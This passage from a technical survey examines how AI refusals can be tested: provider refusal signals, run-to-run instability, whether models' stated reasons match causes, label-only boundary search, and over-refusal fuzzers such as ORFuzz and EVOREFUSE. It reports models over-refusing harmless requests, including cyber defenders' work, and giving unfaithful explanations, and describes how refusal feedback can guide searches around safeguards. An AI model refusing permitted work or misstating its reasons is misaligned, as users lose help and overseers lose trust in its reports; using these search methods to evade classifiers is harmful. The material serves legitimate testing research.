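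Yang and colleagues looked for such mistakes by manually comparing the specifications for 45 drivers with the source code. Among 313 call descriptions, they found three with a wrong command number or other identifier and nine with wrong data types. The low error rate suggests that the specifications mostly described the kernel correctly too, but that evidence comes from the manual check, not from Syzkaller accepting the specifications.

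The new specifications increased Syzkaller's coverage by 2.3% in 24-hour runs. Syzkaller also used them to find 24 previously unknown kernel bugs, none of which it could have found with its existing specifications. Yang and colleagues didn't test a version of KernelGPT without the repair step, so it isn't clear how many of these bugs depended on the 42 repaired specifications.

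## What changes when a learned component issues the rejection

A parser or a database rejects an input by applying rules that a programmer wrote, but when an AI system declines a request, the decision usually comes from a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training. This can be the language model itself or a safety classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a request or a response breaks the developer's rules. A learned component may decline a request in one run and accept it in the next, and the stated reason may not be what caused the refusal.

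### What an AI system returns when it declines

The simplest refusal is ordinary text, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". A test generator will miss it if it reads only the structured parts of a response. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the response's `refusal` field stayed empty even though the model had declined in its text.

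OpenAI documents a separate refusal field for structured outputs, where the developer requires answers in a fixed format that a refusal may not fit. Anthropic uses a stop reason, a code for why the model stopped writing. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request to a recent Claude model, the response has the status code 200, the stop reason `refusal`, a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation. The category and explanation are both empty if the refusal fits no named category.

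Google's Gemini models can have separate filters that block the request or the response. Google's *Safety settings* describes an interface in which a block produces a 400 error with a short code, such as `safety` or `blocklist`. In an older Google format, a block appears as a field in a normal response. A tester who switches formats must change how the generator detects a block, even if the model and filters are the same.

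A classifier can stop a response after the model has begun writing, so some refusals come with part of an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard this fragment, but it shows a tester that the model had started to comply before the classifier acted.

A different model may also answer the request in full. Anthropic lets developers name fallback models, which receive a request after a classifier declines it. OpenAI has rerouted requests without developers asking it to. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Developers can see which model answered in Anthropic's response or OpenAI's request logs. A test generator that doesn't check this will record the other model's answer as an acceptance by the model it was testing.

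### Answers that are neither acceptance nor refusal

Developers are also training models to refuse outright less often. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the older approach as a yes-or-no decision based on the request's apparent intent. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Safe-completion training bases reward on the output instead. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and gains reward for helping, either directly or by indirect means such as suggesting a safe alternative.

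OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments in the same paper are better evidence for the training method, and safe completions also did better in those. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

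Validity feedback is harder to use when a learned component issues the rejection. A parser either accepts a file or rejects it, but an AI system may answer a question about a toxic plant with general safety advice and leave out the dose. Neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes that response well. To detect the omission, the test generator has to compare the answer with the request, which usually requires another language model.

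### How refusals differ from parser and database errors

The table compares the two kinds of rejection on five properties that the methods in the earlier sections depend on.

| Property | Parser or database error | AI system's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input in the same state normally gets the same response | The response can change between runs |
| Location of the cause | Often a position or a named field | Usually none, at best a policy category |
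| Truthfulness of the stated reason | Comes from the check that failed, though the message can be wrong | The model writes it, and it may not match the cause |
| Stability across versions | Changes when the software changes | Can also change with filters, routing and account settings |
| Which component acted | Usually clear | Often unclear |

bFuzzer could build a JPEG header because the parser's response told it which byte was wrong. A refusal normally applies to the request as a whole. A category such as "cyber" narrows the cause about as much as an error code does, and Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger it too.

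Scores give a tester more detail than a yes-or-no signal. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on Google's cloud platform, shows an example of a blocked response with a probability for each type of harm. Dangerous content has 0.95, and the other three types have between 0.11 and 0.23. A tester can see such a score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 even if the response stays blocked. However, the scores rate the model's response, so they can change between runs of the same request.

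The wording of a refusal is a poor basis for automated rules, and the category is a safer signal to record. Anthropic tells developers to display its explanations but not parse them, because the text isn't stable. Its example for the "cyber" category mentions possible cyber harm, while the example from AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, mentions restrictions and a usage policy. Anthropic formerly sent no explanation with these refusals.

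Google's adjustable filters are more predictable in this respect. Google doesn't update them for a model version it has already released, so a tester who keeps using that version keeps the same filters.

A test generator that learns from refusals also has to identify which component issued each one, since the model and the classifier may refuse different inputs. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent on this point. *Handle streaming refusals* states that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text and that only classifiers set the stop reason. An Anthropic billing guide for Claude Fable 5 states that both the model and the classifiers set it, and that the category shows which classifier acted. But the category can be empty even when a classifier refused, so an empty category doesn't prove that the model itself declined.

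Testing tools can blur the difference further. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports refusals by Anthropic's classifiers as `content_filter`. OpenAI uses the same name for a response that its content filter cut off. A tester who compares the two companies' models should therefore save the original responses as well as the framework's labels.

### How often the same request gets a different answer

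A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this affects refusals by sending 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose responses didn't all get the same label.

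| Model | Temperature 0 (5 runs) | Temperature 1 (5 runs) | All temperatures (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 runs offer more chances for a deviation than five. Some of the changes are also small. On average, 24.9% of requests got more than one label over 20 runs, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Other changes are mistakes by the model that assigned the labels, which sometimes labelled identical responses differently. Even so, at least one of the 20 responses complied in 13% of the combinations of request and model (454 of 3,504).

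The variation at temperature zero is surprising because the model makes no random draws at that setting. Larsen attributes it partly to graphics processors, which can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This changes the rounding and occasionally the most probable token. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of requests.

Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Most of the unstable requests were ones where the rules are unclear. Of the 112 requests that involved copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. This makes it harder for a tester to locate the boundary between accepted and refused requests, because the responses are least reliable near it.

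Larsen tested small models without separate filters, using requests that did not disguise their purpose. Larger commercial systems could be more or less consistent.

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* When they fixed the reasoning and let the model write only the final answer, the decision to refuse or comply varied much less. In models trained to imitate another model's output, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine the decision. Much of the randomness therefore comes from the reasoning, which a black-box tester may never see.

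### What 20 runs can establish

Suppose a tester sends the same request 20 times and the model refuses 18 times. With the Beta model that SQLancer++ uses for SQL features, the probability of refusal $\theta$ has the distribution

$$\theta \mid 18 \text{ of } 20 \sim \text{Beta}(19, 3)$$

Suppose a model refuses a request in 18 of 20 runs. With a uniform prior, the posterior distribution for its refusal rate has a mean of 19/22, or about 0.86, and a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.97. Even after 20 runs, the tester doesn't know whether the model refuses this request seven times in ten or almost always.

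A single refusal gives $\text{Beta}(2, 1)$ for the refusal rate, with a mean of 0.67 and a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.99, which rules out very little. A single result is also easy to misread when a generator changes the request after each refusal. If the model refuses 86% of the time and the change has no effect, it still has a 14% chance of accepting the next request. If the generator tries ten such changes, running each once, there is a 78% chance that at least one will appear to work.

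The calculation assumes that the probability stays constant and that the runs don't influence one another. Larsen's 20 runs used four temperatures, so they don't estimate a single probability. On a commercial service, earlier requests can change how the system treats later ones. For example, OpenAI runs additional safety checks on some of its models if an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems flag as risky. These checks can temporarily apply to all the account's requests, whatever their subject. A tester who repeats one borderline request 20 times may trigger them halfway through.

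Anthropic's fallback option can cause a similar problem. After a conversation switches to a fallback model, its later requests go directly to that model for about an hour. The tester can avoid this by turning the fallback off. Account-level checks are harder to avoid. The tester can reduce their effect on the comparison by alternating between the two versions of a request instead of running all of one version first, so that a change in the service affects both about equally.

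### Whether the stated reason is the cause

When a database reports that a column doesn't exist, the message comes from the code that looked for the column. A language model's explanation has no such link to the decision. The model generates it token by token, like any other text, and training rewards explanations that people find acceptable. An explanation can therefore sound right but omit the factor that determined the decision.

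The reasons models give for refusing also depend heavily on the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted the refusals of several models by the kind of justification they contained. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two older Llama models gave none in 68% and 77% of theirs. These figures describe only what the models wrote, so they can't show whether an ethical concern caused any of the refusals.

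The most relevant experiment on what causes a model's rejections concerns a different kind of rejection. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had language models answer a question by choosing from several candidates, each with a short profile. The models then had to name a candidate they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, said it had ruled out a film because the profile "does not mention the director's death". When Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death to that profile and asked again, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence.

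A switch like this could happen because any added sentence draws attention to a profile. Rastogi therefore compared four edits, each starting from the original text:

- The missing fact, added to the rejected candidate's profile.
- An irrelevant sentence of similar length, added to the same profile.
- The missing fact, added to a candidate that the model hadn't mentioned.
- The irrelevant sentence, added to that unmentioned candidate.

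In the first group of tests, which used three models and four candidates per question, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). This suggests that the stated reason had some influence. But the effect wasn't statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six candidates.

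The clearest result was that, with six candidates, the irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to the unmentioned one. This difference had nothing to do with the content of the stated reason, but a tester who had added the sentence only to the rejected candidate would have credited some of the effect to that reason.

Many of the reasons were also false. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints listed a fact as missing when it was in the profile. A tester could catch these errors by reading the profile. Safety refusals may well be harder to verify, because there is no comparable record against which to check a claim that a request "could cause harm". Models also learn to refuse through dedicated safety training, which could make their explanations more or less accurate than in Rastogi's task.

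### Testing a stated reason with controlled edits

The same design works for a refusal if the tester repeats each version. Rastogi didn't need to, because the models ran at temperature zero and gave the original answer again in all 1,264 unedited repeats, but most commercial services are less predictable.

Suppose a novelist asks for a plot summary of a comic detective story set in Lisbon, in which a well-known singer loses a hat. The model declines and says that it doesn't write fiction about real people. To test this reason, the tester prepares two edited requests. One replaces the singer with an invented character and leaves everything else alone. The other, the control, keeps the singer and replaces Lisbon with Vienna. The tester then runs all three versions 20 times in random order, each time in a new conversation. The results might look like this:

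| Version | Refusals in 20 runs | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 0.86 | 0.70–0.97 |
| Invented singer | 6 | 0.32 | 0.15–0.52 |
| Different city | 17 | 0.82 | 0.64–0.95 |

Replacing the singer lowered the refusal rate far more than replacing the city did, so the stated reason is at least part of the cause. If both edits had lowered the rate equally, the model might be reacting to any small change in wording. If neither edit had lowered it, the stated reason would probably be wrong.

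The six remaining refusals indicate that something else matters too. The singer's name may carry other associations, such as a lawsuit in the news. The tester can check this by trying several other real names. The tester can also add a real name to a story request that the model normally accepts. If the model then refuses, the evidence no longer depends on one request.

Twenty runs per version are enough to detect only large effects. The tester needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Checking a single explanation from an AI system can therefore take 180 requests, whereas EmRest could learn a constraint from a few dozen requests to a web service.

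### Search with nothing but a label

A test generator can also ignore the explanation and use only the decision. Researchers who study image classifiers have done this for years. They look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, even when the classifier returns only a label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced a well-known method, the Boundary Attack, in 2018. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's HopSkipJumpAttack later needed far fewer queries.

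In a two-dimensional example, a classifier receives a point $(x, y)$ and returns label A if $x + y$ is less than 10 and label B otherwise. The tester doesn't know this rule, but knows that (2, 2) has label A and that one distant point, (12, 2), has label B. The tester wants to find the smallest move from (2, 2) that changes the label to B.

1. The tester tries the midpoint between the two, (7, 2), and gets A. The next midpoint, (9.5, 2), gets B. After ten such halvings, the tester has located the boundary to within about 0.01, close to (8, 2). This point is 6 units from the start.
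2. The tester takes small steps in random directions from (8, 2). Steps up or to the right mostly give B, and steps down or to the left mostly give A. The average of the steps that gave B points diagonally up and to the right, at a right angle to the boundary.
3. The tester returns to (2, 2), moves in that direction and crosses the boundary at (5, 5), which is only 4.2 units away.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point with 150,528 coordinates, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. The boundary is usually curved, so the search has to repeat these steps many times.

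The method depends on distances that behave smoothly. A pixel can become 1% brighter, two images have a midpoint, and a tiny change in brightness rarely changes what the picture shows. Text has none of these properties. No sentence lies halfway between "Water the plant" and "Sell the house". The number of changed words is a poor measure of distance, because inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

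A language model converts each text into a list of numbers internally, and any two lists have a midpoint. A black-box tester can't send most of these midpoints to the model, because the tester can send only text and most midpoints don't correspond to any text.

Random refusals can mislead a binary search even if the tester finds a natural order for the inputs, such as rewordings that range from harmless to clearly prohibited, because each step relies on the previous label being right. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that a single response matched the majority label 90.3% of the time. At that rate, ten responses in a row would all be right only 36% of the time. The rate is lower close to the boundary, and where the model refuses half the time, even many repeats produce no clear majority.

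### Why a provider may withhold the reason

Anything that helps a tester learn from refusals also helps an attacker get around them. A well-studied precedent from cryptography is the padding oracle, which Serge Vaudenay described in 2002. An oracle in this sense is any system that responds to an attacker's queries, and the term is unrelated to "test oracle".

Some encryption methods process data in blocks of fixed length, often 16 bytes. If a message doesn't fill the last block, the sender adds padding bytes in a prescribed pattern. The receiving server decrypts the message and checks the pattern. Many servers used to return one error for bad padding and a different one for any other problem. Neither error contained any of the message, but an attacker who had intercepted an encrypted message could send altered copies to the server and learn from each error whether the padding was valid. The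 attacker could then use these results to recover the message one byte at a time without the key.

As with bFuzzer, each byte takes at most 256 attempts, so a block of 16 bytes takes at most 4,096 instead of $256^{16}$. The first remedy was to return the same error in both cases, but in 2013 AlFardan and Paterson showed that small differences in response time could still reveal which check had failed. Newer protocols check a message for tampering before decrypting it, so the padding check no longer reveals anything.

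The comparison supports withholding detail from the public, but it has limits. Unlike a padding error, which gave reliable information about a fixed secret, a refusal is unreliable evidence of a boundary that the developer may soon move. The decision also remains visible when the reason is hidden, and work on image classifiers shows that decisions alone can guide a search. Withholding reasons therefore makes a search take more time and resources, but doesn't prevent it.

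Withholding the reason for a rejection also hurts honest users, who can't correct a request if they don't know what was wrong with it. Providers compromise in different ways. OpenAI's message after a failed safety check is "This content can't be shown", with no category. Anthropic names the category but charges for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, among them biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because its classifiers rarely decline harmless requests in them. Refusals in the "cyber" category are free if they arrive before any output.

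### What an authorised tester can receive

The argument for withholding reasons is weaker when the developer knows who the tester is. The developer can verify the tester's identity, limit testing to agreed systems and withdraw access after misuse. It can then keep the public message vague and give the tester details from its internal logs. The most useful details are which component rejected the request, its score, the exact versions of the model and filters, and whether any account-level check was active. These would remove most of the uncertainty about which component acted and whether two runs are comparable.

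Google already restricts access to a setting that turns off automatic blocking by the adjustable filters but still returns their scores. A tester with access can see both the model's full response and how the filters rated it.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces refusals for approved security professionals at two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work on several general models. Daybreak Red adds more models, including some specialised in cybersecurity, for tasks such as authorised penetration testing. Some safeguards remain at both levels.

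An access level that reduces refusals changes the target, so the tester has to record the level of every request. If a request doesn't specify a level, older models use the highest one available to the tester, while models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards apply the standard safeguards. A test script that leaves the level unset could therefore show a jump in refusals after a model update, even if the new model is no stricter than the old one.

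## Over-refusal testing: when the refusal is the failure

The test generators in the earlier sections mostly used rejections to find inputs that the target would accept. A tester checking for over-refusal instead searches for harmless requests that an AI system declines. A coding assistant that won't explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process has failed in the same way as a compiler that rejects a correct program.

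Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, count a response as an over-refusal if it meets three conditions:

- The request is harmless.
- The model refuses it.
- The reason for the refusal is a safety concern.

The third condition excludes refusals with other causes, such as missing knowledge. The first is the hardest to check. A compiler tester can build programs that are valid under the rules of the language, but no comparable rules define a harmless request. An over-refusal tester has to rely on people's opinions or on a judge model that stands in for them as the test oracle. If that judgement is wrong, the tester reports a correct refusal as a bug.

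### People disagree about what is harmless

Zhang and colleagues began with a user study. They sent 10% of the prompts from four collections to five small open models, which gave 2,500 prompt-response pairs. Twenty volunteers then judged whether each prompt was toxic and whether the model had refused it, which took them eight hours on average. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.552, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

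Two of the collections are widely used over-refusal benchmarks. XSTest contains 250 handwritten prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones. The study sampled OR-Bench's "hard" subset, which several models tend to refuse. The volunteers judged about half of these supposedly harmless OR-Bench prompts toxic. They were almost evenly split on nearly a third. A request for help with a convincing replica of a university degree, as a prop, also split them equally, because half thought of diploma fraud.

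A second group of annotators reached a very different result. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had three language-processing specialists label prompts from several benchmarks, and the specialists rated 93% of the OR-Bench prompts safe. The hard subset probably explains part of the gap, and the specialists could also choose "debatable" instead of safe or unsafe. Annotators disagree about other datasets too. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared new human labels with the original ones in WildGuardMix, a dataset of safe and harmful prompts. The labels differed on 27.5% of prompts, and in slightly more than half of these cases the new annotators saw harm in a prompt originally marked safe.

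Wrong labels distort any refusal rate measured on such a benchmark. If half the prompts are actually harmful, a model that refuses exactly those prompts makes no mistakes but gets an over-refusal rate of 50%.

### How ORFuzz chooses and changes prompts

For each target, ORFuzz starts with more than 300 seed prompts taken from known over-refusals. It uses XSTest, OR-Bench and COR, a collection that Zhang and colleagues wrote. COR's prompts ask the target to do a harmless task, such as counting words, on a sentence that requests something harmful.

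The tool sorts the seeds into eight safety categories, including crime, privacy and cybersecurity, because models differ in what they over-refuse. Gemma 2, for instance, was most likely to over-refuse prompts about health, and Llama 3.1 prompts about crime. ORFuzz arranges the seeds in a tree with the categories at the top, and picks from it by score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

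Here $R$ is the total reward that a category or seed has earned, $n$ is how often ORFuzz has chosen it, and $t$ is the number of choices so far. The first term favours seeds with a high average reward, and the second favours seeds that ORFuzz has rarely chosen. After 100 choices, a seed with a total reward of 6 from being chosen ten times scores 1.56, while one with 0.8 from being chosen twice scores 2.55. ORFuzz would choose the latter seed, although its average reward is lower.

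ORFuzz then has DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rewrite the chosen seeds. Some mutations only change the wording, for example by shortening a prompt or combining two prompts. Others insert sensitive words, such as "kill" in place of "end" in the Python question, or move the request to a different setting. It chooses among the mutations with the same scoring formula.

ORFuzz also revises the instructions DeepSeek-R1 follows to mutate seeds. DeepSeek-R1 looks for weaknesses in the current instruction and writes two alternatives. ORFuzz applies all three versions to three seeds, sends the nine resulting prompts to the target and keeps the version with the highest average reward. DeepSeek-R1 then analyses why some versions worked better and uses its conclusions in later rounds.

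### Scoring a refusal

The reward combines three estimated probabilities. Two come from OR-Judge, a pair of models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5 14B on the volunteers' answers. One model estimates $p_{\text{toxic}}$, the probability that the prompt is toxic, and the other estimates $p_{\text{answer}}$, the probability that the target answered it.

The third estimate comes from the target. ORFuzz asks it to classify its own response as a refusal for safety reasons, a refusal for other reasons or no refusal. It ignores the probability of the last option and calculates $p_{\text{safety}}$ as the share that safety has of the other two. The probability of a safety-related refusal and the reward are then

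$$p_{\text{over}} = p_{\text{safety}}\,(1 - p_{\text{answer}}), \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{over}} - p_{\text{toxic}} + 1}{2}$$

Suppose the target refuses a probably harmless prompt, with $p_{\text{safety}} = 0.9$, $p_{\text{answer}} = 0.1$ and $p_{\text{toxic}} = 0.2$. Then $p_{\text{over}}$ is 0.81 and the reward is 0.805. If the prompt is probably harmful, with $p_{\text{toxic}} = 0.8$, the reward falls to 0.505. With the thresholds in the experiments, ORFuzz reports an over-refusal only if $p_{\text{over}}$ is above 0.5 and $p_{\text{toxic}}$ is below 0.5, so it reports only the first case.

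The second case still influences the search. A harmless prompt that the target answers in full, with $p_{\text{over}} = 0$ and $p_{\text{toxic}} = 0.1$, scores only 0.45. ORFuzz therefore scores a correctly refused harmful prompt higher than a correctly answered harmless one. This can help, because softening the harmful prompt may produce an over-refusal, but it also steers the search towards prompts that may not be harmless.

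Asking the target why it refused is risky because its explanation may not match the actual cause. If the target wrongly attributes a safety refusal to something else, $p_{\text{safety}}$ might be 0.1 instead of 0.9. The reward in the first case then drops from 0.805 to 0.445, and ORFuzz both misses a real over-refusal and learns to avoid similar prompts. The opposite mistake produces a false report, for example when a model that can't open a link describes its refusal as a safety decision.

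Because $p_{\text{safety}}$ leaves out the third option, "no refusal", it is still 0.9 if the target assigns 90% to "no refusal", 9% to safety and 1% to other reasons. Whether a response counts as a refusal therefore depends entirely on OR-Judge. Controlled edits, like those to the novelist's request in the previous section, would test the reason for a refusal without asking the target.

### How accurate the judge is

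The table compares three judges with the volunteers. The mean error is the average distance between a judge's estimate and the volunteers' score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Judge | Toxic prompt: mean error | Toxic prompt: F1 | Answered: mean error | Answered: F1 |
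|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Judge | 0.093 | 0.864 | 0.060 | 0.967 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, before fine-tuning | 0.397 | 0.581 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.385 | 0.633 | 0.498 | 0.425 |

The paper's text gives 0.0599 as OR-Judge's error in judging toxicity, but according to its results table, that is the error in judging whether the target answered. OR-Judge is therefore less accurate at the harder task of deciding whether a prompt is harmless.

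OR-Judge may be even less accurate on the prompts ORFuzz uses it for, which no volunteer has seen. Zhang and colleagues divided the 2,500 pairs at random into training, validation and test sets, with 80% for training. Each prompt occurs in five pairs, one per model, with the same toxicity label. Unless they kept each prompt's five pairs in the same set, over 99% of the test prompts also appeared in training, so OR-Judge could have memorized their labels.

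GPT-4o's error of 0.498 is also suspicious, because always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. One possible explanation is that the judges assessed whether a response met the requirements of the request, while the volunteers assessed whether the model refused.

### What ORFuzz found

Zhang and colleagues used each method to generate 450 prompts for each of the five models. For comparison, they adapted GPTFuzz, a fuzzer designed to find harmful responses, to look for over-refusals. They also ran four reduced versions of ORFuzz.

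| Method | Average share of over-refusals |
|---|---|
| ORFuzz | 6.98% |
| ORFuzz without a varied starting set of seeds | 6.22% |
| ORFuzz with random choice of mutations | 5.11% |
| ORFuzz with random choice of seeds | 4.36% |
| ORFuzz without revised mutation instructions | 3.16% |
| OR-Bench's rewriting method | 1.91% |
| GPTFuzz | 0.58% |
| Direct request to DeepSeek-R1 for such prompts | 0.40% |

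Revising the instructions made the largest difference. The paper's text gives 3.82% as the rate without this step, but that figure is the size of the drop. ORFuzz's average corresponds to 157 over-refusals in 2,250 prompts, including 72 on Llama 3.1 and six on Phi-3.5. The differences between the reduced versions are uncertain because the numbers are this small and there is no measure of variation between runs.

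ORFuzz uses OR-Judge both to guide the search and to count the results, which can inflate the measured over-refusal rate. Suppose 5% of the generated prompts trigger real over-refusals, and OR-Judge recognises all of them but also wrongly counts 2% of the rest. The measured rate is then 6.9%, and more than a quarter of the reported cases are false. The search can make this error worse, because each false case earns a high reward and leads to more prompts like it.

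OR-Bench's method and the direct requests don't use OR-Judge while generating prompts, so they can't benefit from its mistakes in this way. GPTFuzz does use it but found only 0.58%, so the shared judge probably doesn't explain all of ORFuzz's lead. People would have to label a random sample of the cases to find out how many are real, and the paper reports no such check.

Zhang and colleagues then collected 1,855 prompts that at least three of the five models had over-refused. Ten models over-refused these prompts at an average rate of 63.56%. Five of the ten were the models used to select the prompts, so their average would be at least 60% if their responses didn't change. The other five were Qwen 2.5 models of other sizes and versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Qwen 2.5 3B (51.10%) and 14B (70.94%) played no part in the selection, so their results are good evidence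 that the prompts transfer between related models. None of these rates measures how often a model refuses ordinary harmless requests. All ten models are also small and, by late 2026, well behind current ones.

### EVOREFUSE: a safety check before the score

Whereas ORFuzz subtracts harmfulness from the reward, the search method of Wu and colleagues removes harmful prompts before scoring. In each round, EVOREFUSE takes these steps:

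1. GPT-4o rewrites the current prompt in several ways, by adding a misleading context, sensitive words or strong emotion. It also explains why each version is harmless.
2. GPT-4o acts as a judge, considers these explanations and removes any version that it finds unsafe.
3. EVOREFUSE scores the remaining versions on the target. GPT-4o combines parts of the best ones into new prompts, which go through the same check and scoring.
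4. The highest-scoring prompt becomes the starting point of the next round if it beats the current one, and sometimes even if it doesn't.

A simple count of refusals would be a poor score, because most harmless prompts almost never cause one and nearly every candidate would get zero. EVOREFUSE instead draws $K$ responses from the target and calculates

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p_k + \lambda\, c_k\right]$$

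A small classifier estimates $p_k$, the probability that response $k$ is a refusal. The confidence $c_k$ is the average log-probability that the target gave to the tokens it wrote, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $p_k$ rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the first term increases by 2.3, so the search can detect progress long before the target refuses outright.

Wu and colleagues derived this score from a lower bound on the log-probability of refusal. They left out a term for the variety of the target's responses because refusals tend to follow fixed phrases. That assumption fits older models better than newer ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 72% of the 144 refusals GPT-4o gave without a reason were identical, while newer models vary their wording more.

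In the last step, EVOREFUSE accepts a lower-scoring prompt with probability $\exp(\Delta F/\tau)$, where $\Delta F$ is the difference in score and the temperature $\tau$ falls from round to round. A prompt that scores 0.1 lower has a 37% chance of being accepted at $\tau = 0.1$ and a 14% chance at $\tau = 0.05$. Accepting some lower-scoring prompts keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of prompt.

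GPT-4o writes, defends and judges the prompts, so it may miss the same kind of harm at every stage. The three specialists still rated 93% of the final 582 prompts safe and only 2% unsafe. However, they also rated 93% of OR-Bench's prompts safe, and the volunteers in the ORFuzz study might have been stricter.

Nine models, mostly from 2024, refused between 12% (a Mistral model) and 74% (Claude 3.5) of the 582 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, which EVOREFUSE had used as its target, refused 65% of them, compared with at most 14% of the prompts in any other benchmark. Claude's rate shows that the prompts also trigger refusals in models that were not used in the search.

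Wu and colleagues found that small wording changes could reverse a refusal. Llama 3.1 refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but complied when they changed these words to "bold" and "burst". They concluded that the model reacts to alarming words and neglects the context. They published only a handful of examples, which they edited themselves, so these don't show how common the effect is.

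They also used EVOREFUSE's output to reduce over-refusal. When they trained Llama 3.1 only on a safety dataset, its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 11% to 47%. Adding 3,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data lowered the rate to 6%. The model still refused 96% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another benchmark, compared with 94% before any of the training.

### Refusals to cyber defenders

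Prompts from real users avoid some of the problems of generated ones. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama 3.3 70B (6.6%). The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing a system's configuration, but none of those about analysing logs.

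Every prompt came from an authorised defender, but the model couldn't verify this, and an attacker could have sent some of the same text. So whether such a refusal is a failure depends on whether the tester judges it by the user's actual purpose or only by what the model could know.

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Judging by these percentages, only about 120 prompts contained such a word, and they account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals. One that used only these words and claims of authorisation ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one 57% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 83% for one that used a numerical representation of the prompt's whole meaning. A test generator that only replaces single words is therefore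 likely to find only some of the causes of refusal.

Surprisingly, the models refused prompts that mentioned authorisation more often than those that didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). These prompts said, for example, that the user belonged to the defending team. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely.

To test this, they had a language model remove the claims from refused prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. (An appendix introduces the experiment as one that removes offensive terms, but the instruction it prints tells the model to preserve them.)

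The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. If only the refused prompts were reworded, the refusal rate could fall but not rise, and some of those prompts might have been answered on a second attempt even if unchanged. The percentages also imply about 130 to 140 prompts that claimed authorisation, so roughly a dozen changed responses produced the whole drop. In the one published example, the rewriting changed the stated purpose as well as the reference to a competition. A fair test would also repeat the original prompts and include a control edit that keeps the claim of authorisation.

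Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. On a sample of 200 responses, this method agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it classified 50% of the responses as refusals, while people classified 35% that way. One of its patterns matches warnings that something "could be misused", so a helpful answer with a caution can count as a refusal. The true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones, and part of the difference between groups of prompts may reflect how often the models add warnings.

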